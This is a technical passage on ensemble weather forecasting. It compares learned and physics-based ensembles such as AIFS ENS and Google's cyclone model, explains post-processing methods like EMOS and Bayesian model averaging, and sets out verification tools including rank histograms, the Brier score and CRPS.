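Across all the 2025 cyclones, the typical error after correction was about 11 knots, statistically indistinguishable from that of Google's cyclone model. In the North Atlantic and East Pacific, both were about as accurate as the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center. The coarse forecasts evidently contained much of the information needed to predict intensity, even though the winds they predicted were much too weak. But the test used single forecasts, so it does not show whether an ensemble would give good probabilities of a dangerous storm.

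Google's model learns intensity directly. Its developers trained it on global weather and records of nearly 5,000 past cyclones, using a 28 km grid. In results published in *Nature* in August 2026, its forecasts of track, intensity and the extent of strong winds gave more than a day of extra lead time over other leading models, averaged over cyclones from 2023 and 2024. Three-day forecasts typically missed the storm's position by about 100 km. Google DeepMind says researchers do not yet fully understand how the model predicts intensity so well on such a coarse grid. ECMWF's result suggests this is partly because a good deal about a cyclone's strength can be inferred from its surroundings.

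The model also helped the National Hurricane Center forecast the rapid intensification of Hurricane Melissa before it struck Jamaica in 2025. Google ran 50 members per forecast at the time and raised this to 1,000 in 2026. A large ensemble estimates more precisely how often the model produces rapid intensification, but it cannot correct the model if that frequency is wrong. Maier-Gerber and colleagues found that all the systems they compared still underestimated the peak of some rapidly strengthening storms.

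### Record-breaking weather and other weaknesses

Average scores depend mostly on ordinary weather. In 2026, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reported in *Science Advances* that physics-based models did better than learned ones on record-breaking extremes. Beucler and colleagues see this as a general difficulty with events outside the range of the training data. The equations of motion still apply when a temperature exceeds every earlier value, but a network has no examples of such temperatures to learn from. This matters for an ensemble because people most need reliable probabilities for events outside their past experience.

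When Storm Hans brought up to 446 mm of rain in 24 hours to the southern Alps in April 2025, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and AIFS ENS both gave early signs of an extreme event but predicted too little rain. AIFS ENS was further off, probably in part because of its coarser grid. Two weeks later, AIFS ENS did better than the physics-based ensemble in a French heatwave, predicting higher and more accurate temperatures from about seven days ahead. These are only two cases, but they fit ECMWF's advice that AIFS cannot represent peak values in features smaller than its grid spacing.

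ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* lists several other faults. Unphysical patterns can appear in pressure and low-level temperature after day 10, especially over high ground, and cloud fields look coarser than the rest of the forecast. The ensemble also has too much spread for a range of variables, including temperature at a height of about 1.5 km between days 2 and 8. Lang and Magnusson suggest that the perturbations to the starting states are responsible. ECMWF sized them for the physics-based ensemble, whose forecasts have larger errors.

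A learned model can also do worse when its starting states improve. ECMWF changed its data assimilation in May 2026, and Sleigh (2026), in *ECMWF Updates*, describes the new analyses as more accurate. But Clare, Hahner and colleagues, in *Implementation of AIFS v2*, found that errors in near-surface temperature rose by up to 20 per cent when the first version of AIFS started from them. The network had adapted to the characteristics of the old analyses, including their faults. Further training on the new analyses removed almost all of the added error, though a little remained in the Arctic. A major change to the physics-based system is therefore likely to require retraining the learned model.

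### Choosing an ensemble

Operational evidence now favours a learned ensemble for forecasting large weather systems, cyclone tracks, and temperature several days ahead. A learned ensemble is also the practical choice when forecasters need hundreds of members or very frequent updates. They should still check how the model performs for the quantity they need, since AIFS ENS has a clear advantage for temperature but not everywhere for wind.

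A physics-based ensemble is still better for forecasting heavy rain in steep valleys and other features that a 30 km grid cannot represent. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* calls the 9 km system indispensable for fine detail and for processes that link the atmosphere with the ocean, land and ice. WeatherNext 3 has narrowed the gap in surface detail, but its upper-air grid is still about 25 km. When the weather may break records, a forecaster should give the physics-based ensemble more weight, even if the learned ensemble has better average scores.

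Many forecasts already combine physics-based and learned methods. AIFS ENS starts a learned forecast from a physics-based analysis, and NeuralGCM combines the two within one model. ECMWF is also working on learned corrections to its physics-based forecasts. A forecaster who has both kinds of ensemble can use a large learned one to estimate how likely each possible cyclone track is, and a few detailed physics-based forecasts to examine the rain the cyclone might bring.

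If every member counts equally when ensembles are pooled, a learned ensemble with 1,000 members would overwhelm a physics-based one with 51, even though having more members doesn't make the learned model more accurate. Forecasters can instead give each ensemble a fixed share of the weight, based on its past performance for that variable and lead time. Even then, pooling may not improve on the better ensemble, because it does so only when the separate ensembles are overconfident, and AIFS ENS often has too much spread. Forecasters may therefore need to correct its starting perturbations before pooling its members with others.

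## Turning ensemble members into probabilities

The simplest way to get a probability from an ensemble is to count members. If 15 out of 50 members predict more than 10 mm of rain in a town tomorrow, the raw probability of that much rain is 30 per cent. This figure can be wrong because 50 members are a small sample of the forecasts the system could have made, or because the system predicts heavy rain too often or too rarely. Adding members reduces the sampling error, but correcting the system's bias requires comparing its past forecasts with observations.

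### Sampling error and missed events

If each of M members has the same chance p of exceeding a threshold, independently of the others, the share that exceeds it typically differs from p by

√[p(1 − p)/M]

With an event probability of p = 0.3 and an ensemble of M = 50 members, the standard error of the estimated probability is about 6.5 percentage points, so the same system could easily have produced the event in 12 or 18 members instead of 15. With 1,000 members, the standard error is 1.4 points.

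Counting members works worst for rare events. If an event has a 1 per cent chance, the probability that none of 50 members shows it is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. The probability that exactly one shows it is about 31 per cent, and that two or more do, about 9 per cent. The raw estimate is therefore 0, 2, or at least 4 per cent, and never the correct 1 per cent. With 1,000 members, the chance that none shows the event falls to about 1 in 23,000, and the typical sampling error is 0.3 percentage points.

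An event that occurs in none of the 50 members can still happen. If the real outcome behaves like one more member, it is equally likely to take any of the 51 places when they are all ranked by value, so it will lie above all 50 members about 2 per cent of the time.

These figures assume that the members are independent. If the 50 members were 25 pairs of almost identical forecasts, the sampling error in the rain example would be 9.2 points instead of 6.5. ECMWF has built its members in pairs, but with opposite perturbations, so early in the forecast the two members of a pair tend to fall on opposite sides of the control forecast. The count can then be more accurate than the formula implies.

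Whether the members come from the right distribution matters more than how many there are. Suppose that tomorrow's temperature follows a bell curve with a mean of 20 degrees and a standard deviation of 3, but the members follow one with a mean of 19 and a standard deviation of 2. The true chance of exceeding 25 degrees is 4.8 per cent, but each member has only a 0.13 per cent chance of doing so. Adding members would not correct the error, because the fraction above 25 degrees would converge on 0.13 per cent.

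### Why raw counts are usually overconfident

In *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles* (2005), Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues examined two-day forecasts from a five-member ensemble for the Pacific Northwest. Five members divide the scale into six intervals, four of them within the ensemble's range, so the outcome should fall within that range two-thirds of the time. The range contained only 29 per cent of the observed temperatures and 54 per cent of the pressures. Raftery and colleagues think this is almost inevitable, because most ensembles represent only some of the sources of error, and those only partly.

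ECMWF's much larger ensemble has a realistic spread for the large-scale flow, but not for the weather near the ground. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) found that the ensemble's spread for temperature over land in 2022 was about two-thirds of the typical error at short lead times and 88 per cent after five days.

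The results for wind are worse. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, compared forecasts from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and AIFS ENS with measurements at more than 9,000 weather stations in the autumn of 2025. The raw forecasts of both ensembles scored worse than using each station's last 50 measurements as the forecast. After statistical correction, both beat that baseline up to 11 days ahead, so the members did contain useful information, but counting them gave poor probabilities. This is partly because a station measures the wind at one spot, perhaps behind a hill, while the model predicts an average over a box many kilometres across.

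### Correcting the mean and the spread

The standard correction is a form of regression called ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), which Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues set out in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*. For temperature, it replaces the members with a normal distribution, the bell curve. When the members are interchangeable, the distribution is

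N(a + b·m, c + d·S²)

where m is the ensemble mean, S² is the variance of the members, and the two entries in brackets are the mean and variance of the corrected forecast. The numbers a and b remove bias. The number c adds uncertainty that the ensemble always leaves out, and d determines how much the corrected uncertainty varies with the day's spread. If the spread has been no guide to the error in the past, the fit makes d almost zero.

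Suppose that past forecasts for a town give a = 3.7, b = 0.9, c = 3 and d = 1.5, and that today's members have a mean of 27 degrees and a standard deviation of 2. The corrected mean is 3.7 + 0.9 × 27 = 28 degrees, and the corrected variance is 3 + 1.5 × 4 = 9, so the corrected standard deviation is 3. If the members follow a bell curve, about 7 per cent of them (three or four out of 50) exceed 30 degrees. Correcting the mean alone raises the probability of exceeding 30 degrees to 16 per cent, and correcting the spread as well raises it to 25 per cent.

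The computer chooses a, b, c and d to give the lowest average CRPS over a set of past forecasts. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the score is

CRPS = σ · {z[2Φ(z) − 1] + 2φ(z) − 1/√π}, with z = (y − μ)/σ

where y is the outcome, φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of z. If the town reaches 31 degrees, the uncorrected bell curve scores 2.9 and the corrected one 1.8. If it reaches only 27, the uncorrected curve is better, by 0.47 to 0.83. The fit balances many such days. Gneiting and colleagues also tried maximum likelihood, the more traditional way of fitting, but it penalises a few very bad misses so heavily that it made the forecasts too wide.

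Correction can also narrow a forecast's range. In May 2000, five members predicted pressures between 1003.7 and 1016.8 millibars at Hope Airport in British Columbia, a range that should hold the outcome two-thirds of the time. The corrected range with the same probability was 1007.3 to 1011.9 millibars. Over the preceding 40 days of forecasts, disagreement among the members had been a poor guide to the size of the error, so d was close to zero and the disagreement had almost no effect on the corrected range. If the disagreement that day had reflected real uncertainty, the corrected range would have been too narrow.

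Other quantities need different curves. Wind speed cannot be negative, so Kocsis and Baran cut the bell curve off at zero. Rainfall needs a separate probability for no rain and a curve with a long tail for the amount. *Skill of global raw and postprocessed ensemble predictions of rainfall* (2017) gives an example for five-day rainfall at Ouagadougou in Burkina Faso, with a tiny chance of no rain and a 10 per cent chance of more than 174 mm.

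### Averaging, mapping and neural networks

A single bell curve cannot represent a forecast that splits into groups. Bayesian model averaging, the method of Raftery and colleagues, puts a separate curve around each member's bias-corrected forecast and adds them up:

p(y) = w₁g₁(y) + w₂g₂(y) + … + w_Kg_K(y)

Here g_k is the curve around member k, and the weight w_k is the estimated probability that member k is the best one. The variance of the combined distribution is the spread between the members plus the variance of a single curve. A raw ensemble includes only the spread between the members, so that spread can be related to the error and still be too small.

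In a forecast for Packwood, Washington State, in June 2000, two of the five ensemble members predicted about 11 degrees and the other three predicted 17 to 19. The combined probability curve had two peaks, with 46 per cent of the weight on the two colder forecasts. A single curve centred on the weighted average would have peaked near 15 degrees, which no member had predicted. The observed temperature was about 19.5, above every raw forecast but inside the corrected 90 per cent range. The member closest to it had a weight of 0.03, because its past forecasts had almost duplicated those of two others. Over the whole test, the 90 per cent ranges contained 90 per cent of the observed temperatures and were about a third as wide as ranges based on climatology. Weights are most useful when the members come from different models, since there is no reason to prefer one of ECMWF's 50 perturbed members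 to another.

Quantile mapping is simpler. If 40 mm of rain is the 95th percentile of the model's past forecasts for a place, and 55 mm is the 95th percentile of the rain that fell there, every forecast of 40 mm becomes 55 mm. This gives the forecasts the right long-run distribution, but it does not account for how well each forecast matched that day's weather. Quantile mapping would leave forecasts chosen at random from past weather unchanged, so it cannot by itself correct overconfidence.

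Neural networks can use much more information, such as other forecast variables, the station's location and the time of year. A network could learn, for instance, that forecasts for a valley are too warm only on clear, calm nights. *Neural networks for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts* (2018) uses EMOS as its baseline, and its networks still produce the mean and spread of a distribution. *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts* (2026) compares ways of extending corrections to places between weather stations.

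Some networks adjust each member using all the others, which makes the members depend on one another. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) finds that the usual training scores then no longer give a fair comparison between ensembles of different sizes. This is a problem because past forecasts often have far fewer members than today's.

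More flexible methods need more data. Kocsis and Baran compared EMOS with quantile regression, which fits each percentile separately without assuming a shape for the distribution. EMOS generally scored better for the first few days of the forecast, probably because it has so few coefficients that they can be fitted separately for each station. When ECMWF compared several methods at weather stations, EMOS gave the best results for every quantity tested.

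### Forecasting the past again

Gneiting and colleagues trained their pressure correction on the latest 40 days of forecasts. The coefficients were unstable with fewer than 30 days, and the model's seasonal errors changed too much over more than 45. A window this short leaves out weather from other seasons, so a correction trained on 40 days in spring is fitted without any examples of an August heatwave.

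A reforecast solves this by running today's model from the analysed state on dates in past years. In the system that Hagedorn and colleagues used, ECMWF did this every Thursday for the same calendar date in each of the previous 18 years, with 4 perturbed members instead of 50. Combining five neighbouring weeks gave 90 past cases from the same time of year. For temperature near the ground at short lead times, subtracting the ensemble's average error over the last 30 days improved the CRPS by about 20 per cent, and EMOS trained on reforecasts improved it by more than 25 per cent. The benefit varied from place to place. The correction removed a large bias at Bologna, where the terrain is complicated, but changed little at London.

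Hamill, Hagedorn and Whitaker (2008) found that correcting short-range temperature forecasts takes little training data, while rainfall and longer forecasts benefit from a large set. At long range the predictable part of the weather is small compared with the errors, so measuring it takes many cases. They also found that a corrected American model from 1998 beat ECMWF's uncorrected 2005 model, but that ECMWF's was much better once both were corrected. Comparing raw ensembles can therefore be a poor guide to which one will be more useful after correction.

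### Keeping places and hours together

Suppose two towns on the same river each have a 20 per cent chance of heavy rain. The chance that both get it could be anything from 0 to 20 per cent, and the risk of a flood downstream depends on that figure. Each raw member contains a complete weather map, so a forecaster can estimate the figure by counting the members in which both towns have heavy rain. Correcting the forecast for each town separately produces two distributions but loses how rain in one town relates to rain in the other. Correcting each hour separately likewise loses how rain in one hour relates to rain in the next.

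*Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling* (2013) describes a method that uses the raw members to restore the connection. The method takes as many evenly spaced quantiles from each corrected distribution as there are members, then arranges them in the same rank order as the raw forecasts. This invented example has three members.

| Member | Raw, town A | Raw, town B | Corrected, town A | Corrected, town B |
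|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 mm | 15 mm | 27 mm | 20 mm |
| 2 | 8 mm | 6 mm | 12 mm | 9 mm |
| 3 | 13 mm | 2 mm | 18 mm | 4 mm |

Member 1 was the wettest in both towns, so it gets the largest corrected value in both. Each town keeps its corrected distribution, and each member again represents plausible weather along the whole river.

The result is only as good as the model's own pattern. The method also has to order members at random when they tie, as happens where many of them forecast no rain. The Schaake shuffle instead takes the order from weather observed on past dates. Those patterns are real but may not suit the present situation. According to *Generative machine learning methods for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (2022), comparisons have often found little difference between the two methods. *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (2026)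 lists several refinements, including one that picks past dates on which the forecast resembled today's.

### Pooling several centres' ensembles

Forecasters can also count members from several centres together, which accounts for some of the errors in each model. Much of the evidence comes from TIGGE, an archive that has collected global ensemble forecasts since October 2006. *TIGGE at 20* (Lock, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) reports that the archive covers 13 centres.

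Hagedorn and colleagues compared TIGGE forecasts from the winter of 2008–09 and found that pooling the ensembles of the four best centres, including ECMWF, beat ECMWF's ensemble alone, but pooling all nine did not. Every member counted equally, so ECMWF had 44 per cent of the weight in the smaller pool and only 21 per cent in the larger one, which also included some poor models. The other three of the best four centres, pooled without ECMWF, could not beat it. Pooling improved temperature forecasts near the ground mainly by widening the spread, and it hardly helped with the large-scale flow, where ECMWF's spread was already good.

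The four-centre pool did not beat ECMWF's corrected ensemble, but the pool received at most a simple bias correction because only ECMWF had reforecasts. Hamill, Hagedorn and Whitaker found that combining the corrected American and ECMWF forecasts was better than using either alone, which suggests that centres should correct their ensembles before pooling them. The pool may then need another correction, because disagreement between centres widens a spread that was already right.

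### When past errors mislead

All these corrections assume that the model will keep making the same errors, but an upgrade changes them. Ten days after an upgrade, three-quarters of a 40-day training set still comes from the old model. If the old model was 1 degree too cold and the new one has no bias, the correction will make the forecast about 0.75 degrees too warm. Reforecasts made with the new model avoid the problem, but the centre has to produce them for every major upgrade.

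Extremes are harder, because even a long record contains few of them. Kocsis and Baran found that a few very high winds in the training data could completely distort the fit, so they had to add a penalty on large coefficients. A correction that works well on ordinary days can also give the wrong probabilities in the tail. Wessel and colleagues tested this on temperatures in 2022 that broke the 1979–2017 record for the place, month and hour.

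| Ensemble | Records above every member | Records observed for each one forecast |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physics-based, raw | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| ECMWF physics-based, with EMOS | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| GenCast, raw | 11–21% | 0.94–0.96 |
| WeatherNext 2, raw | 9–17% | about 0.97 |

The middle column covers lead times of up to five days, and the last column covers forecasts three days ahead. Even a perfect ensemble would miss more than 2 per cent of records, because records are by definition unusually high. But the raw physics-based ensemble missed far more than the others and gave records too low a probability. EMOS overcorrected, forecasting about 39 per cent more records than occurred, probably because the tail of its bell curve was too heavy.

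The two learned ensembles did better without any correction. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues had found learned models worse at predicting records, but they mainly tested single forecasts, and training on squared error pulls those towards the average. The results of Wessel and colleagues therefore remove much of the reason for preferring the physics-based ensemble for record heat. However, those results cover only one year, and ECMWF did not move its ensemble to a 9 km grid until June 2023.

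A warming climate causes another error that grows with lead time. At long lead times, the ensemble mean contains little information, so the fitted b is small and the corrected forecast stays close to the average of the training years. If the local climate has since warmed by 1 degree, and the model's forecasts have warmed with it, the corrected forecast will be 1 − b degrees too cold. That is 0.1 degrees when b is 0.9 and 0.7 degrees when b is 0.3. Forecasters can avoid this error by applying the correction to departures from a normal temperature that rises with the trend, provided that warming has not also changed how much the temperature varies around that normal.

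## Checking whether the probabilities can be trusted

A single outcome can refute a probability forecast only if the forecast was 0 or 100 per cent. If a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain and it rains, this does not show that the forecast was wrong, because rain should follow a 30 per cent forecast three times in ten. A dry day would not have shown that it was right either. Dirkson and Buehner (2025) explain in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* that the forecast distribution should ideally match the distribution of the real outcome on every occasion, but each occasion supplies only one outcome.

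Forecasters therefore pool many cases, but even then the test is fairly imprecise. After 100 separate forecasts of a 30 per cent chance of rain, anything from about 21 to 39 rainy days is consistent with a correct probability.

### Reliability and sharpness

A forecasting system is reliable if events happen as often as its probabilities imply. For example, events forecast with 80 per cent probability should happen 80 per cent of the time (Buizza and Richardson, 2017, *25 years of ensemble forecasting at ECMWF*).

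Reliability alone does not make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecast of a 30 per cent chance every day is perfectly reliable. But this forecast, known as climatology, does not help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

A reliable forecast can still lack sharpness, which is how close its probabilities are to 0 or 100 per cent, or how narrow its predicted range is. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, not on what happens, so forecasters can easily achieve it by exaggerating their confidence. They usually aim to make forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them reliable. In a chaotic system, this becomes harder at longer lead times because errors grow, and a reliable ensemble has to spread out until it gives the same probabilities as climatology.

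### The reliability diagram

To draw a reliability diagram, forecasters group the occasions on which the system gave the same probability. They plot that probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency of the event on the vertical axis. For a reliable system, the points lie along the diagonal. If they all lie above it, the event happens more often than the system predicts. If the system is overconfident, the line is too flat. For example, events given a 10 per cent probability might happen 25 per cent of the time, and events given 90 per cent might happen only 75 per cent of the time.

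A small ensemble can look overconfident even when its members come from the right distribution. Suppose an event has a 30 per cent chance every day, and an ensemble draws ten members at random from climatology. Exactly one member will show the event on about 12 per cent of days, and exactly five will show it on about 10 per cent of days. The forecast probability is 10 per cent in the first case and 50 per cent in the second, but the event happens 30 per cent of the time in both, so the line plotting observed frequency against forecast probability is horizontal. Dirkson and Buehner note that this effect is strongest when predictability is low.

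### The rank histogram

A reliability diagram tests one event at a time, such as more than 10 mm of rain, while a rank histogram tests the ensemble's whole range. To make the histogram, the forecaster sorts the members of each forecast from lowest to highest and records where the outcome falls among them. Over 5,100 forecasts, a reliable 50-member ensemble should have about 100 outcomes in each of the 51 possible positions.

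If the histogram is U-shaped, the outcome falls at or beyond the edges of the ensemble too often, which usually means the spread is too small. A dome-shaped histogram means outcomes fall near the middle too often and the spread is too large. A slope indicates bias. For example, if the outcome usually ranks near the top, the members' forecasts are too low.

These readings can be wrong when the histogram mixes different situations. If an ensemble is too cold in winter and too warm in summer, many outcomes fall in the highest places in winter and the lowest in summer, so the combined histogram is U-shaped even if the spread is right. If the ensemble also has too much spread in spring and autumn, the dome from those seasons can fill in the middle of the U and flatten the histogram. Thomas Hamill demonstrated this cancellation in 2001. One remedy is to draw a separate histogram for each kind of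 forecast and check that every one is flat.

### Comparing the spread with the error

Another test compares the variance of the members with the squared error of their mean. If the members and the truth are statistically interchangeable, then on average

mean squared error of the ensemble mean = [(n + 1)/n] × variance of the members

where n is the number of members and the variance is the sum of squared deviations from their mean divided by n − 1. The factor (n + 1)/n, familiar from Leith's formula, allows for sampling error in the mean. It adds 20 per cent to the expected squared error for five members and 2 per cent for 50. Without this correction, a perfectly good five-member ensemble would appear to have too little spread.

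Bias and observation errors can also make the spread look too small. Suppose the members have a variance of 3 squared degrees and the mean squared error against thermometers is 5. If thermometer errors contribute 1 and a constant bias of one degree contributes another 1, the remaining error is 3, which matches the members' variance. The bias still needs correcting, but not by increasing the spread.

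Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, report that average spread and error matched very well for the large-scale flow in winter 2024–25. For temperature at a height of about 1.5 km, the spread was too small, and more so than in previous years.

Even if the spread matches the error on average, it may not be large on the days when the error is large. To test this, Haiden and colleagues group forecasts by spread and calculate the typical error in each group. One day ahead, the spread is only a moderate guide to how the error varies from day to day and place to place. By day 6, the spread of the main centres' ensembles generally captures these variations well.

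### A fault that both tests can miss

Dirkson and Buehner prove that an ensemble can be unreliable even when it has no bias and its spread equals its error. In idealised experiments, they also find that the rank histogram can fail to reveal this fault, which arises when the members vary too much or too little from day to day compared with the real weather.

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose a town's temperature differs from normal by a predictable part, typically 4 degrees in size, and an unpredictable part, typically 3 degrees. The typical total departure is therefore √(4² + 3²), or 5 degrees. Suppose also that an ensemble exaggerates the predictable part by half, so its mean typically departs from normal by 6 degrees and has an error of √(2² + 3²), or 3.6 degrees. If the members' spread is also 3.6 degrees, it matches the error, and if everything follows bell curves, the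 rank histogram is flat too.

The forecasts are nevertheless badly wrong on unusual days. When the predictable part is 8 degrees above normal, the ensemble members centre on 12 degrees above, and the outcome is below the ensemble mean 91 per cent of the time. On equally cold days, the outcome is above the mean just as often. On near-normal days the spread is too large, which produces a dome in the rank histogram that offsets the errors from hot and cold days.

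Comparing the members' long-run variability with that of the real temperature reveals the fault. Each member typically departs from normal by √(6² + 3.6²), or 7 degrees, whereas the real temperature departs by 5. Dirkson and Buehner recommend checking the long-run mean and variance of the members against those of the truth, and whether the members correlate with the truth as strongly as with one another. In this example, the members' correlation is 0.69 with the truth and 0.73 with one another.

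The distinction matters when a centre decides what to fix. If the members had a spread of only 3 degrees, a centre using either test would conclude that it needed more spread. Adding spread would make the test results perfect but leave the error of the mean at 3.6 degrees, whereas removing the exaggeration would reduce that error to 3. Dirkson and Buehner warn that adjusting an ensemble to pass these tests can make its forecasts worse. This is a practical concern because operational centres often rely only on comparing spread with error.

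### The Brier score

Reliability tests do not show which of two reliable systems is more useful. For that, forecasters use scores that depend on both reliability and the ability to tell one situation from another. The Brier score, familiar from the comparison of bred and singular vectors, does this for a single event. Over T forecasts it is

BS = (1/T) Σ (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is the outcome (1 or 0), and lower is better. The table applies it to the town where it rains on 30 per cent of days. The ensemble can distinguish drier days from wetter ones, which are equally common.

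| Forecast | Stated chance of rain | How often it rained | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climatology | 30% every day | 30% | 0.21 |
| Reliable ensemble | 10% or 50% | 10% or 50% | 0.17 |
| Overconfident ensemble | 0% or 60% | 10% or 50% | 0.18 |

The reliable ensemble scores 0.04 better than climatology because it separates the two kinds of day. The overconfident ensemble separates them equally well but scores 0.01 worse than the reliable one, because each of its probabilities is off by 0.1 and 0.1² is 0.01. It still beats climatology, which is reliable, so a somewhat unreliable forecast can be more useful than a reliable one.

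The Brier score is "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term does not depend on p, and the first is smallest when p = q.

Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. Suppose the score were the absolute difference between p and o, rather than the squared difference. A forecaster who believed the chance was 30 per cent would expect a score of 0.42 from saying so, but a better score of 0.30 from saying 0 per cent. Such a score would encourage forecasters to say 0 per cent whenever they believed the chance was below one half.

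### Scoring the whole distribution

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which developers use to train learned ensembles and fit statistical corrections, extends the Brier score to a whole range of values. At every possible threshold, it takes the forecast probability that the outcome will be no higher than that threshold. It squares the difference between this probability and what happened, then adds up the results over all thresholds:

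CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − H(x − y)]² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than x, y is the outcome, and H is 0 below the outcome and 1 above it. Because each threshold contributes a Brier score, the CRPS is proper too. It has the same units as the quantity being forecast, and for a single-valued forecast it equals the absolute error.

For M ensemble members, *Trajectory learning for ensemble forecasts via the continuous ranked probability score* (2025) gives the equivalent formula

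CRPS = (1/M) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/2M²) Σ Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

As in the two-member score used to train AIFS ENS, the first term measures how far the members are from the outcome, and the second rewards differences among the members.

Suppose that the members are 2, 4 and 6 and the outcome is 5. The distances from the outcome are 3, 1 and 1, which average 1.67. The differences between members are 2, 4 and 2, and the double sum counts each of them twice, giving 16. The score is therefore

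1.67 − 16/18 = 0.78

This version is slightly unfair to small ensembles. The double sum includes each member's difference from itself, which is always zero, so dividing by M² understates how far apart two different members typically are. Dividing by M(M − 1) instead corrects this and gives

1.67 − 16/12 = 0.33

The corrected score estimates how a very large ensemble from the same distribution would have scored. For a reliable system, the ordinary score is on average a third worse with three members, and 2 per cent worse with 50, than with a very large number. The corrected score is better for comparing systems with different numbers of members, while the ordinary score is better for judging the particular set of forecasts a user receives.

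Meteorologists often convert the CRPS into a skill score:

skill = 1 − CRPS of the forecast / CRPS of climatology

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and one no better than climatology has a skill of 0.

A forecast's average score can improve even when new faults appear. After ECMWF's upgrade in November 2024, the CRPS for near-surface wind in the northern winter improved by 12 per cent at day 1, partly because the ensemble had greater spread. But some individual members produced rather extreme scenarios, and Haiden and colleagues expected ECMWF to reduce the spread somewhat in a later version.

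### How much ensembles have improved

Progress can be measured by how far ahead an ensemble keeps a given level of skill. Buizza and Richardson put the gain for the large-scale flow over the Northern Hemisphere at about 1.5 days per decade since the mid-1990s. Their own example shows a slightly slower gain of two days in 16 years. The table gives their figures and later ones from ECMWF.

| Quantity | Earlier | Later |
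|---|---|---|
| Large-scale flow, lead time with the same skill | 3 days in 2001 | 5 days in 2017 |
| Daily rainfall outside the tropics, lead time at which skill falls to 0.1 | about 3 days in 2002 | about 7 days in 2017 |
| Share of day-5 temperature forecasts with a CRPS above 5 degrees | about 7% around 2005 | about 3% in 2025 |

ECMWF reports that for temperature about 1.5 km above the ground in Europe, the lead time at which skill falls to 0.25, averaged over 12 months, passed 10 days for the first time in 2024. It stayed high in 2025. Progress in forecasting rainfall seems to have slowed, since Haiden and colleagues still describe the rainfall measure in the table as capturing skill at about seven days.

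For rainfall, learned models have since added half a day to a day, as already mentioned. For the large-scale flow, Haiden and colleagues put learned single forecasts about a third of a day ahead of ECMWF's physics-based one. The second version of ECMWF's single learned forecast, introduced in May 2026, gained three days over the first in the stratosphere, according to ECMWF's *Newsletter No 187* (2026). The first version was weak there, and the figure does not apply to everyday weather near the ground.

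Scores also vary because some years are easier to predict than others. To allow for this, ECMWF compares its ensemble with forecasts from the older, unchanging system behind ERA5. It turns each single ERA5 forecast into a bell curve, using the mean and standard deviation of the errors over the previous 30 days. If both systems improve in the same year, the weather was probably easier to predict. In the latest tropical cyclone season that Haiden and colleagues examined, ECMWF's three-day position error fell to a record low of just under 150 km. ECMWF's advantage over the ERA5 forecasts had hardly changed in several years, so part of the improvement came from a more predictable season.

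### A wrong forecast or an unlikely outcome

In the French heatwave of 30 April 2025, temperatures rose well above what ECMWF's physics-based ensemble had predicted. This single miss could have been chance, because the temperature in any one town should exceed every member of a reliable 50-member ensemble about seven times a year.

However, Lang and Magnusson report that the ensemble was too cool even 24 hours ahead, when errors are normally small. It also underestimated temperatures in similar conditions during the late spring and early summer of 2025. Repeated errors in the same direction are evidence of a fault in the forecasting system, because unlikely outcomes should not keep falling on the same side of the forecast. ECMWF was still investigating the cause when Lang and Magnusson wrote.

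AIFS ENS did better although it started from the same ECMWF analysis. This suggests that the fault lay in the physics-based model rather than the starting state. The evidence is not conclusive, because a machine-learning model can learn to compensate for faults in the analysis.

A few failures can be enough to show that an ensemble is unreliable. Suppose the temperature exceeded all 50 members on six of 20 separate days with similar forecasts. With a reliable ensemble, the chance of this happening at least six times is less than one in 500,000. But the calculation is valid only if someone chooses the 20 days using only the forecasts. Choosing days because they turned out unusually hot would make even a perfect ensemble's forecasts look too cool.

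### Judging only the extremes

Scoring forecasts only on days when a disaster happened, as people naturally do afterwards, rewards exaggeration. Suppose a damaging storm strikes on 1 per cent of days. A reliable forecaster gives a 40 per cent chance on the most threatening 2 per cent of days and 0.2 per cent on the rest. An alarmist who predicts a storm with certainty every day would score better on the storm days, despite being wrong on the other 99 per cent.

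| Days included | Brier score, reliable forecaster | Brier score, alarmist |
|---|---|---|
| Only days with a storm | 0.49 | 0 |
| All days | 0.007 | 0.99 |

The Brier score is proper only when it includes the days on which the event did not occur. A forecaster can focus on extremes and keep the score proper by counting only high thresholds in the CRPS, such as temperatures above 35 degrees, while still scoring every day, so that false alarms count against the forecast.

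### Using the model to mark its own work

An analysis is convenient for scoring forecasts because it provides a value for every place on the map, but it shares some of the model's errors. Suppose a short forecast is 5 degrees too warm in a place with few observations, and data assimilation corrects only a fifth of the error. The analysis is still 4 degrees too warm, so the forecast scored against it appears to be only 1 degree too warm.

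The choice of reference can change which centre scores best. ECMWF's two-day forecasts of low-level tropical winds have the smallest overall error when compared with weather balloon measurements, but not when each centre's forecasts are compared with its own analysis. Haiden and colleagues explain that smoother analyses and forecasts can lower the error against a centre's own analysis but help less against balloon measurements.

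Observations are a more independent check, though they contain errors and are scarce over oceans. Another centre's analysis covers those gaps, but it may share data and methods with the forecast being tested. A result is much more convincing if it holds against both observations and an independent analysis.

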